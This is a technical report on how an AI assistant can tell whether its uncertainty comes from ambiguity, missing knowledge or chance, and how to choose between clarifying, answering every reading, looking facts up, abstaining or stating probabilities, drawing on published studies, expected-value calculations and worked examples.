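# Matching an AI assistant's response to the source of its uncertainty

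## The kinds of uncertainty and the responses available

AI assistants often receive requests that they cannot answer with certainty. The uncertainty can come from ambiguity, missing knowledge or chance. A request is ambiguous when it could mean several things, each with its own answer. Knowledge is missing when the assistant lacks a fact that someone could find. Chance is the source when the outcome is random, so nobody can know it yet. Each source calls for a different response, and a response that fits the wrong source is a mismatch.

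### Three requests

"Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" is a real search question with two possible answers. It comes from AmbigQA, a collection of questions whose possible readings annotators wrote out, and *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of ambiguity. Merry Clayton sang on the Rolling Stones' recording, and Lisa Fischer sang the part on tour. An assistant can know both facts and still be unable to tell which name the user wants. A direct answer, which gives one name as if the question had one reading, helps some users and misleads the rest, who get no sign that another reading exists.

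Two responses work here. The assistant can ask a clarifying question before answering ("Do you mean the recording or the tour?"), or it can answer every reading by naming both singers and saying where each of them sang. Here, the second option takes only one sentence and saves the user a turn. Looking the song up does not help, because documents about it name both singers and can't show which one this user meant. Declining to answer withholds two correct names. Answering "60% Merry Clayton, 40% Lisa Fischer" wrongly suggests that there is doubt about who sang on the recording and who sang on the tour.

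The question "Who composed the song 'Glad to Be Unhappy'?" has one reading and one answer, Richard Rodgers, though few people know it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model given a version of this question answered "Randy Newman" and stated its confidence as 0.9. The remedy for missing knowledge is retrieval, which means looking the information up in documents, a database or the web before answering. If the assistant has nothing to search, or the search fails, the remaining response is abstention, a plain statement that it does not know. Abstention is distinct from refusing a request on policy grounds. A clarifying question would not help, because the request is already clear and the user doesn't know the name. A hedge, wording such as "probably" that weakens a claim, would still give the user the wrong name. A list of candidate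 composers with a probability for each would be honest, but less useful than the correct name, which one search would find.

The last request is "Will it rain tomorrow?" Suppose the assistant knows where the user is and has already fetched the latest forecast, so the user has nothing to add and a second search would return the same forecast. The assistant can respond with a distribution, which lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities, such as 70% rain and 30% dry. The user can then decide whether to carry an umbrella. Answering "yes" would hide the 30% chance of a dry day, and "I don't know" would withhold the forecast. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) recommends "I do not know" for a question about the weather of 2050. That seems right for a particular day so far off, although even then the climate record would support rough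 probabilities.

The three requests leave out a case that Liu and colleagues include in their benchmark, where the model's ability may be the limit. They gave a model a question together with documents that contained the answer, and if the model still got it wrong, they attributed the failure to limited ability. Nothing in such a case is ambiguous, missing or random. Longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, may help, as may a larger model. An assistant that mistakes this limit for one of the other sources will search for documents it already has, or ask for clarification from a user who was already clear.

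### Samples and confidence figures

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. To produce a reply, the software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore yield different replies on different runs, and the model defines a probability distribution over replies. Sampling several answers means running the question several times and keeping all the results. Baan and colleagues sample ten answers and call the set a "belief state". If six of the ten name Merry Clayton and four name Lisa Fischer, the model's probability for Clayton is roughly 60%.

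One has to group replies by meaning before counting them. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, point out that "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" are different strings with the same meaning. They also warn that the probabilities reflect how plausible a text is given the training data, not how likely the text is to be true.

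An assistant can derive a confidence figure from such counts or write one out when a prompt asks. Confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually check this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence, comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps. Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, had an average stated confidence of 87% on factual questions but an accuracy of 35%. Their training lowered the average confidence to 40%, with accuracy at 36%.

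### What a confidence of 50% leaves open

Even a perfectly calibrated assistant would not know from its confidence alone what to do next. Suppose its samples split evenly between Clayton and Fischer on the first request and between Rodgers and Newman on the second, and the forecast for tomorrow is a 50% chance of rain. In each case the assistant's confidence in either answer is 50%.

| Request | Where the 50% comes from | Confidence after a clarifying question | Confidence after a lookup |
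|---|---|---|---|
| Singer on Gimme Shelter | Two readings, with a different singer for each | Close to 100% | 50% |
| Composer of "Glad to Be Unhappy" | Two candidate names, at least one of them wrong | 50% | Close to 100% |
| Rain tomorrow | The forecast itself | 50% | 50% |

A rule such as "abstain below 60% confidence" would treat all three questions alike, but it would suit only the composer question, and only when no search is possible.

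When a question is ambiguous, it is unclear what a confidence figure measures. Baan and colleagues scored direct answers to the AmbigQA questions in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.1% when an answer had to match one reading, picked at random to stand for what the user meant, and 75.6% when it could match any reading. A confidence figure that is well calibrated to the first score would be about 16 points too low for the second.

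Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that an assistant talking to a person should go beyond a numerical estimate of its uncertainty and explain which possibilities it is considering, why it cannot decide between them and what further information would help. They accept bare numbers when the recipient is another program, since a program can check a number against a threshold more easily than it can interpret an explanation.

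The idea of choosing the next move in a conversation by weighing probabilities and consequences predates language models. Baan and colleagues trace it to work on spoken dialogue systems that Eric Horvitz and Tim Paek published in 2000. One of their programs offered aloud to help with a calendar and listened for the reply. It assigned a probability to each thing the speaker might have intended (acceptance, refusal, a remark meant for somebody else) and a utility to each pairing of an intention with an action. In one session, with other people talking in the background, a muffled "yes" made acceptance the most likely intention, but the program asked the user to repeat the reply because that had a higher expected utility than going ahead. Horvitz and Paek dealt with uncertainty about what the speaker had said and meant, while an assistant that answers questions about the world must also deal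 with missing facts and chance.

### "Aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Much of the literature divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, terms from statistics and engineering whose meanings vary between papers. In statistics, aleatoric uncertainty is chance. Yang and colleagues' survey gives the example of a fair coin, where no further information would let a model predict heads at better than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which further information can reduce. But the survey also classes ambiguity as aleatoric, and its examples of vague input include the sentence "She watched the man with binoculars". An assistant can resolve that ambiguity by asking whoever wrote the sentence one question, whereas no question would help it predict the coin toss.

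Research on clarifying questions often follows this wider usage. Baan and colleagues note that uncertainty about the input is "sometimes called aleatoric". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the word to doubt about the user's goal in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, but caution that their labels are only operational. The caution is needed because disagreement among candidate models is the epistemic part of the usual entropy decomposition, but when Li and colleagues apply the same formula to candidate interpretations of the user's goal, disagreement among those interpretations is the aleatoric part.

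Specialists also disagree about how to define uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought and illustrate the conflict with a simple example. A learner has to predict a yes-or-no outcome and has narrowed the possible models to two, one that puts the probability of "yes" at 0 and one that puts it at 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means how far the remaining models disagree, but close to zero if it means how many models remain.

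Guo and colleagues use the two terms in yet another way, to describe how a wrong answer is expressed. They call a confident error "epistemic" and a hedged one "aleatoric", and they separate the two either by a stated confidence of 0.5 or by having a second language model judge the tone of the reasoning. The Randy Newman reply counts as epistemic. The retrained model's answer that Spanish Town became Jamaica's capital in 1704, given with a confidence of 0.05, counts as aleatoric, although the model again lacked a fact (the reference answer is 1534). They report that training cut the epistemic share of errors from 92.4% to 34.9%. A reader who took "epistemic" in its statistical sense might conclude that the model had learned most of the facts it lacked, but its accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

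In this report, ambiguity means uncertainty about what the user wants. It includes underspecification, where a request leaves out a detail that the answer depends on. Missing knowledge means uncertainty about a fact that the assistant or someone else could find, and corresponds to "epistemic" uncertainty in statistics. Chance means uncertainty that no available information can remove, and corresponds to "aleatoric" uncertainty.

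### Mixed cases

Many requests involve more than one source of uncertainty. Li and colleagues describe a customer who asks an airline's assistant for a later flight. Only the customer can say what "later" means, while the ticket number and the available seats are in the airline's systems. One assistant found out what the customer meant, but then asked for the ticket number, which it could have looked up. Another looked up the reservation and the flights, never asked what the customer meant, and booked the wrong flight. Li and colleagues also sorted 19,022 steps from a benchmark of simulated retail and airline service by where the missing information was. It was in the world in 89.1% of steps and with the user in 10.9%. Those proportions are specific to customer service with a database, whereas 58.5% of the AmbigQA search questions that Baan and colleagues used were ambiguous.

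Ambiguity and missing knowledge also affect each other. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The paper defines the world answer support, *W*, as the set of answers that are correct under some reading, and the model-realizable support, *M*, as the part of *W* to which a particular model gives non-negligible probability. The question is ambiguous for any model, because *W* has more than one member. But a model whose *M* contains only Johansson has no second answer to offer. If it asks which film the user means and the user says 1967, it has to search or admit that it doesn't know. In the paper's tests, larger models generally had a larger *M*, but even the strongest fell well short of *W*.

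In an experiment, Baan and colleagues replaced each ambiguous question with a version that spelled out the intended reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B's rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Baan and colleagues attribute such small gains to a lack of factual knowledge. When a model lacks that knowledge, a good clarifying question achieves very little on its own.

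A question about tomorrow's rain is also a mixed case without the earlier assumptions. If the user gives no location, the request is ambiguous, and if the assistant has no forecast, it lacks a fact. How much of the remaining uncertainty counts as chance depends on what information the assistant can get. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, use a similar test for engineers, calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Kirchhof and colleagues apply this idea to chatbots. The remaining uncertainty is irreducible given only what the conversation has supplied so far, but it is reducible if the chatbot can still ask another question or run a search, and it stays reducible until the chatbot stops asking.

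Once a die has landed under a cup, its number is fixed, but an assistant that can't look under the cup can still only give each face a one-in-six chance, as it did before the roll. Similarly, an assistant without a weather service can only report how often it rains at that time of year. With access to one, it could look up part of what it had to treat as chance.

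## Choosing a response by its expected value

Every response takes some of the user's time. A clarifying question adds a turn, a lookup adds a wait, and an answer that covers every reading of a request is longer than one that covers a single reading. A response is worth that time if it makes a right answer sufficiently more likely, which it can do only if it addresses the source of uncertainty that is present. To apply decision theory here, the assistant estimates how likely each response is to end in a right answer, converts that probability into an expected score, subtracts a penalty for the user's time, and picks the response with the highest result.

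Scoring answers as right or wrong works well when a question is ambiguous or knowledge is missing. It works less well when the outcome depends on chance, because a stated probability distribution is valuable for the decisions it lets the user make.

### When answering beats abstaining

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −*c* and an abstention 0. The penalty *c* expresses how bad an error is compared with how good a right answer is, so with *c* = 2 one wrong answer cancels out two right ones. If the assistant's answer is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is

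*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *c*)*p* − *c*

The expected score for answering is above 0, the score for abstaining, only if *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, about 0.67 for a penalty of 2 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. Without a penalty, the threshold is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply it to tests of language models. They point out that most popular benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so a model that guesses never scores worse than one that admits ignorance. They propose choosing a threshold *t* first and stating it in the instructions together with the matching penalty, *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 0.75, that formula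 gives a penalty of 3, although their list of examples has 2. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that search documents before answering, sets the penalty at 4, which puts the threshold at 0.8.

The rule needs a value for *p*, the model's chance of being right, and a penalty doesn't supply one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the same score, states that the score favors abstaining below the threshold but does not ensure that the model can estimate *p* accurately.

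### Two worked examples

These examples use invented numbers, with *c* = 2 throughout. In the first, a request has two readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the assistant has a 0.95 probability of knowing the fact under either. An answer to the wrong reading counts as wrong. An answer to both readings counts as right if the part the user wanted is right. Asking a question lowers the value by 0.15, and a full answer lowers it by 0.05 per reading. In the second example, the question is clear, but the assistant has only a 0.4 probability of knowing the answer. A lookup raises that probability to 0.9 and lowers the value by 0.05.

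| Request | Response | Chance of a right answer | Score before cost | Cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings | Answer the likelier one | 0.665 | −0.005 | 0 | −0.005 |
| | Ask, then answer | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| | Answer both | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Eight readings | Ask, then answer | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| | Answer all eight | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
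| Clear question, fact uncertain | Answer | 0.4 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| | Abstain | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Ask, then abstain | none | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| | Look up, then answer | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

When a question has two readings, the direct answer scores slightly worse than abstaining, even though the assistant almost certainly knows both facts. Answering both readings scores best. With three readings, answering all of them scores the same as asking a clarifying question, and with more than three, asking scores best.

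A lookup would help little with the ambiguous request. Even if it made the assistant certain of both facts, an answer to the more likely reading would still be wrong 30% of the time, for a net score of 0.05. Asking the user doesn't help with the clear question. In general, according to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has positive value as information only if the reply changes the assistant's beliefs, what it has permission to do, or the value of its later actions.

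A clarifying question is worth less when the model also lacks knowledge. Suppose the chances of answering each user's question correctly, before and after clarification, matched the averages that Baan and colleagues measured. With *c* = 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash should then abstain before clarification, and the expected value of its answer afterward would be only 0.06, less than the 0.15 penalty for asking. Qwen3-8B, which is right about a third of the time with or without clarification, should always abstain. A model that could tell which answers it knew would do better than these averages suggest, because it could give those answers and abstain on the rest.

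### Expected regret

Expected regret is how much an assistant expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. Let *g* stand for something the user might want, P(*g*) for its probability, and U(*g*, *r*) for the score of response *r* if the user wants *g*. The expected regret of choosing response *a* is

Σ P(*g*) × [max U(*g*, *r*) − U(*g*, *a*)]

where the sum runs over everything the user might want and the maximum over all available responses. For the response that looks best on current information, this equals the expected value of perfect information. It is also the most that any question about what the user wants can be worth.

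If the assistant in the first example cannot answer both readings, its best response without asking is to abstain, which scores 0. Knowing the reading would raise its expected score to 0.85, so its expected regret is 0.85. Without the penalty for errors, answering the more likely reading has an expected score of 0.665, and knowing the reading would raise that to 0.95, so the expected regret falls to 0.285. If asking a question lowers the score by 0.5, the assistant should ask when errors are penalized and guess when only accuracy is scored.

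The result changes again if the assistant can answer every reading. With two readings, the full answer falls short of the ideal only by the penalty for covering both, so expected regret is 0.10 and a question, with its penalty of 0.15, isn't worth asking. With eight readings, expected regret is 0.40, and the question is worth asking.

Real questions rarely bring perfect information, so an assistant has to estimate what a particular question would bring. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to statistics and decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s, and notes that Rao and Daumé used it in 2018 to rank clarifying questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model carry out the calculation:

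1. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible replies and how likely each one is.
3. It revises its probabilities for each reply and finds the best action under them.
4. The method averages the value of those actions, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.

It asks the question with the highest result, or acts at once if no result is above zero.

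A simpler policy is to keep asking clarifying questions until uncertainty about the user's intent falls below some level, but a question can remove much uncertainty without changing which answer is best. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared methods based on uncertainty alone with REVOIR, a program that estimates the value of each clarifying question. The tests used ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, the uncertainty-based methods gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

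### How people choose between asking and acting

In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues tested whether people weigh uncertainty against the effort a response takes in this way. In their first experiment, 125 participants each read four short scenes, such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks there are. They chose among a clarifying question, a full list and two partial lists, each covering one category, such as soft drinks. The customer was equally likely to want either category under high uncertainty, and almost certain to want a particular one under low uncertainty. The experimenters put either two or four items in each category to vary the effort of giving a full answer.

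With the longer list, participants asked a question more often when uncertainty was high (a difference of 1.58 in log-odds, 95% credible interval 0.75 to 2.48). With the shorter list, they gave the full list more often when uncertainty was high (2.00, interval 0.87 to 3.74). There was no credible increase in questions about the shorter list, but the experiment cannot rule out a small effect (interval −0.99 to 0.58). The worked example has the same pattern, with a full answer when there is little to list and a question when there is a lot.

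The second experiment used instructions instead of questions and had 120 participants, with two exclusions for failed attention checks. In one scene, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each of several actions, including opening a particular cabinet and asking which one the friend meant. The possible mistakes also varied in severity, from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

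| Change in the scene | Rating of a clarifying question | Rating of direct action |
|---|---|---|
| From no uncertainty to low | +19.9 | −25.9 |
| From low uncertainty to high | +0.03 (no credible change) | −7.9 |
| From cheap mistakes to costly ones | +4.5 | −6.6 |

More serious mistakes made people more inclined to ask, but this effect was much smaller than the effect of having any uncertainty at all. The second row does not fit a graded rule, in which the inclination to ask rises with expected regret. Someone who opens a cabinet at random is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two thirds of the time with three, so expected regret is higher with three, but people were no more inclined to ask.

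Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this as a two-stage decision, in which people first decide whether they know enough to act, roughly by a threshold, and only then make a graded comparison of the available actions. The data also fit a threshold on regret, if a one-in-two chance of error is already enough to exceed it. Testing a scene with a 5% or 10% chance of error would help distinguish the two explanations. Some of the gradual fall in direct action may come from the design, since each cabinet had its own slider and participants may have spread their ratings over more of them. Most of the effect on asking came from questions about which object the speaker meant. For questions about how or when to do something, the effects were in the same direction but not statistically credible.

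The formal model covers the first experiment. A partial list scores 1 if it matches what the customer wants and 0 otherwise, while the full list always scores 1 minus a penalty for its length. The best answer's expected regret is the smaller of the chance that the customer wants the less likely category and the penalty for the full list. The fitted chance averages 0.49 under high uncertainty and 0.17 under low uncertainty, and the fitted penalty averages 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one. Expected regret is therefore 0.32 for the long list under high uncertainty, 0.17 for the long list under low uncertainty, and 0.11 for the short list in both cases.

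The probability of asking rises with regret along a shallow S-shaped curve and passes one half at a regret of 0.18. At the average estimates, it is about 62% in the condition with the highest regret and between 44% and 49% in the others. Strict maximisation would mean always asking in the highest-regret condition and never in the others.

The model fitted the data better than versions that ignored either cost or uncertainty, but it did not predict participants' tendency to pick whichever partial list came last in the description. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not extend it to the second experiment because they saw no common scale for comparing a long answer with a broken door. They also did not vary how burdensome it was to ask, so the experiments don't show how much less people ask when a question is more of a burden.

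### Separating the estimates from the decision

In many assistants, one call to a language model both judges the situation and chooses the response. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, proposes separating these steps. One component estimates the relevant quantities, which Sun calls signals, such as the probability that the assistant has enough information to act. A fixed, explicit rule then maps the signals to an action. The rule might select the permitted action with the highest expected reward minus weighted penalties, or compare one signal with a threshold. When something goes wrong, a developer can check whether the estimate, the rule or the execution caused the problem.

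Sun tested the idea mainly on Granite 4 Micro, a small IBM model. In one task, the model had to create a calendar entry from a request that lacked up to four required details. A version that left the choice of response to the model's prompt succeeded in 75% of runs with two details missing, 60% with three and 10% with four. A version with a separate check for missing details always succeeded. With Llama 3 8B, the version with the separate check succeeded in only 75% of runs when one detail was missing. In most of the failures, the estimate and the decision to ask were correct, but the component that wrote the question asked about details the user had already given. Restricting it to the missing details raised success to 100%.

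In another task, the model had to decide whether to retrieve more passages before answering. On 50 questions whose answer appeared only after further retrieval, the prompted version succeeded 14% of the time and a version with a separate estimate 88% (the paper's running text gives 12% and 86%). In 64% of the prompted version's failures, the model wrote that the answer was missing from the passages but stopped anyway. The gap exaggerates the benefit of separation, because a rule that always used the full retrieval budget would have succeeded on all 50. The version with a separate estimate did save some retrieval, using an average of 1.34 of the two extra rounds allowed.

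In a third task, searching a database for a person, the separated version succeeded every time in the hardest scenario, while the prompted version succeeded 35% of the time. But the separated version also kept an updated list of remaining candidates, which the prompted model did not have when it made its decision. The comparison therefore shows the value of tracking the search as much as the value of an explicit rule.

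Moon's tests are stronger evidence for keeping the rule outside the model. They cover 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt stated the threshold and told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen or stayed the same. Moon then used separate software to apply the threshold to an estimate of correctness that he had recalibrated on questions with known answers. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

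The separate threshold still depends on good estimates. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another set at a threshold of 0.75, the system scored worse than if it had abstained on every question. His experiments covered models of up to 32 billion parameters but not the largest commercial systems, which may follow a stated threshold better.

### When the costs to the user are unknown

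The obvious objection to this method is that nobody knows the right penalties. A figure such as 0.15 for asking a question is a guess, and the right figure varies with the person and the moment. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it causes, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question and describe modelling users' mental effort as an open research problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that several tasks may compete for one person's attention. A question about one task then uses attention that another may need, while a search doesn't.

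The best response is often the same over a wide range of penalties for a wrong answer. In the example with two readings, asking beats answering the likelier one at any penalty, and beats abstaining at any penalty below 16. Answering both readings beats asking by 0.05 at any penalty, because the two responses are equally likely to end in a right answer. The choice between them depends only on whether the user would rather read an extra line or reply to a question. For the clear question, a lookup is best at any penalty below 8.5. The penalty matters more when no lookup is available, because an answer with a 0.4 chance of being right is then worth giving only if the penalty is below about 0.67.

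Another reply is to let someone set the penalties openly. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, so that everyone knows what the system should aim for. REVOIR bases its penalties on word budgets set by the user. A message within the budget carries no penalty, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared methods across many exchange rates between answer quality and effort. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can use this kind of comparison to see where the preferred method changes.

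An error also does less harm when the user can easily correct it. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated users correct a wrong answer, REVOIR, running on a small Llama model, asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods they tested needed more. Answering first and waiting for a correction makes sense when the user can spot the mistake, as with a misread request. It is riskier when the assistant lacks a fact, since a user who doesn't know who composed a song can't tell that the name is wrong.

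An assistant that knows the penalty for asking a question can still decide badly, because it must also estimate how much the question will gain. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games that awarded 1 point for a correct animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. They told the method the penalty for each question and compared it with simpler policies, each tuned to that penalty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method beat the best simpler policy by 0.34 to 1.36 points when the penalty was 0.05 or less, but lost by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20. At 0.20, the best policy was never to ask, which scored 0. The method scored −0.96, so it must have asked questions that lost more points than they gained.

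## Finding out where the uncertainty comes from

The calculations above assumed that the probability of each reading and the assistant's chance of knowing each fact were known. In practice, an assistant has only the request, its own sampled answers and what it can infer from them. Several methods for finding the source of the uncertainty vary one thing, such as the wording of the request or the documents supplied, and measure how the answers change.

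### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how widely a set of answers is spread. If a model gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), the entropy in bits is −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*). It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. Semantic entropy is the same quantity calculated after grouping the answers by meaning. Like a confidence figure, it doesn't show why the answers differ.

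Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, divide the figure into two parts:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the request. A clarification here is a sentence that fixes one reading, not a question to the user. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that "this country" refers to the US.
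2. The answering model answers the request several times with each clarification attached.
3. A language model groups the answers by meaning, which gives a probability distribution over answers for each clarification.
4. The method averages these distributions and splits the entropy of the average.

The split is

H(*Y* | *x*) = I(*Y*; *C* | *x*) + E[H(*Y* | *x*, *C*)]

where *x* is the request, *Y* the answer and *C* the clarification. The last term is the average entropy that remains once a clarification has fixed the reading. The term I(*Y*; *C* | *x*), called mutual information, is the part of the entropy that disappears. It is large when different clarifications lead to different answers, and Hou and colleagues treat it as the uncertainty due to ambiguity.

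| Request | Total (bits) | Due to ambiguity | Remaining | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely readings, with a different and certain answer for each | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ask, or answer both |
| Clear question, two equally likely candidate answers | 1 | 0 | 1 | Look it up |
| Fair coin, not yet tossed | 1 | 0 | 1 | State the probabilities |
| "Name a moon of Mars", answered half the time with Phobos and half with Deimos | 1 | 0 | 1 | Give either moon |

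The method identifies the ambiguous request, but it gives the same figures for ignorance, chance and a free choice between two right answers. Hou and colleagues can treat the remaining entropy as a lack of knowledge only by assuming that ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, which isn't true of a coin toss. A successful lookup would distinguish ignorance from chance, but a search that finds nothing is less informative because the fact may be recorded elsewhere.

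The split also handles mixed cases. In the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book*, suppose the user is equally likely to mean either film, and the model is certain of the answer for the 2016 film but finds two names equally likely for the 1967 one. The total uncertainty is then 1.5 bits, with 1 bit from the ambiguity and 0.5 from not knowing the 1967 answer. The assistant could ask which film the user means and search if the reply is 1967.

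If the model instead answers "Scarlett Johansson" under both clarifications, every term is 0 and the ambiguity goes unnoticed. Clarifications must specify only what the user means. A set that gives away the outcome, with clarifications such as "the coin lands heads", would cause the opposite error by making the coin's remaining 1 bit of uncertainty look like ambiguity.

Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions, sampling ten answers at a time. They evaluated the ambiguity term by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen unambiguous one, which is 50% for guessing. The method reached 71.7% with clarifications from GPT-4, compared with 54.9% for semantic entropy and 55.0% for asking the model how sure it was that the question was ambiguous. The method's AUROC rose to 89.8% when human annotators' readings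 replaced the generated clarifications.

Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the readings. AmbigQA notes that many of its ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages, so a model that lacks knowledge may also fail to notice that a question is ambiguous. The method did better, with 81.3%, on a set of instructions that Hou and colleagues had made ambiguous in obvious ways. When they ran it again on the clarified requests, the ambiguity term dropped sharply, as it should.

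### Reading the disagreement among answers

The content of conflicting answers can also point to the source. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Some sampled answers name Robert Borden and mention that he served until July, while others name Arthur Meighen and mention that he took office in July. The model can evidently produce both facts, and the answers differ because "in 1920" is ambiguous. When a model was asked about the energy changes in a flashlight, half its answers described the battery as supplying electrical energy and half as supplying chemical energy. That question is clear, and the wrong answers share a misunderstanding of what a battery stores, which is chemical energy.

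Their method samples ten answers to each question and keeps only questions whose entropy exceeds 0.89. It then shows the question and all ten answers to a second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, which attributes the disagreement to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. The prompt presents the answers as those of a fictional character called Tom, because earlier research suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own. Belief-Augmented Generation, from Baan and colleagues, also starts from sampled answers but chooses a response without first classifying the source of the disagreement.

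To check the labels, Nan and colleagues wrote a clarified version of each question and measured how much the entropy fell. It should fall most for the questions that the second model had labeled ambiguous.

| Questions and answering model | Diagnosed as ambiguity | Diagnosed as both | Diagnosed as missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
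| OpenBookQA (school science), Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order is as predicted every time, and stayed the same when Llama 3 8B did both jobs. But clarification also removed between a quarter and a half of the uncertainty that the method had attributed to missing knowledge. Either many of those labels were wrong or the clarified questions contained hints about the answer. Nan and colleagues favor something like the second explanation, that clarification helps the model understand the question. They acknowledge that the test can't measure how often the diagnosis is correct, because there are no true labels to compare against. The labels seem to carry some information about the source, though on GPT-3.5's science questions the difference is only four percentage points.

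When the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, the second model also identifies the missing fact or concept, and a web search finds a passage about it. On uncertain physics questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, adding the passage raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 29.6% to 72.2%. Llama 3 8B improved only from 28.3% to 34.8%. The baseline had no passage, so any relevant search might have produced some of the gain.

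Nan and colleagues examined 40 uncertain physics and chemistry questions by hand. Even with the passage, the model got 23 of them wrong, mostly through faulty logic or slips in long calculations. The label "missing knowledge" therefore includes some failures that looking up information can't fix. Liu and colleagues classify these as limited ability in their benchmark.

### Ambiguity without disagreement

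Nan and colleagues' method first filters questions by entropy, so it never examines a question that the model answers the same way every time. This is a serious gap because models tend to settle on one reading of an ambiguous question, as Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Don't You Know?*.

Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks the context needed to answer it. GPT-5 rewrote existing questions into these forms, and human annotators checked and corrected them. The researchers then tested 16 ways of scoring uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1. They rated each method by how much discarding the most uncertain answers improves the rest, on a scale where 0 is no better than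 discarding at random and 1 is a perfect ordering.

| Questions in the test | Semantic entropy | Confidence stated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Single right answer | 0.589 | 0.611 |
| Several right answers | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| Single right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.444 | 0.422 |

These are averages over the five models, and all 16 methods did worse when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. Uncertainty scores were too high for questions with several good answers and too low for ambiguous questions. If a question has *N* equally good answers, a model that spreads its probability evenly gives each one 1/*N*, and its uncertainty score rises to log *N* even though every answer is right. On ambiguous questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than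 for wrong answers to clear questions.

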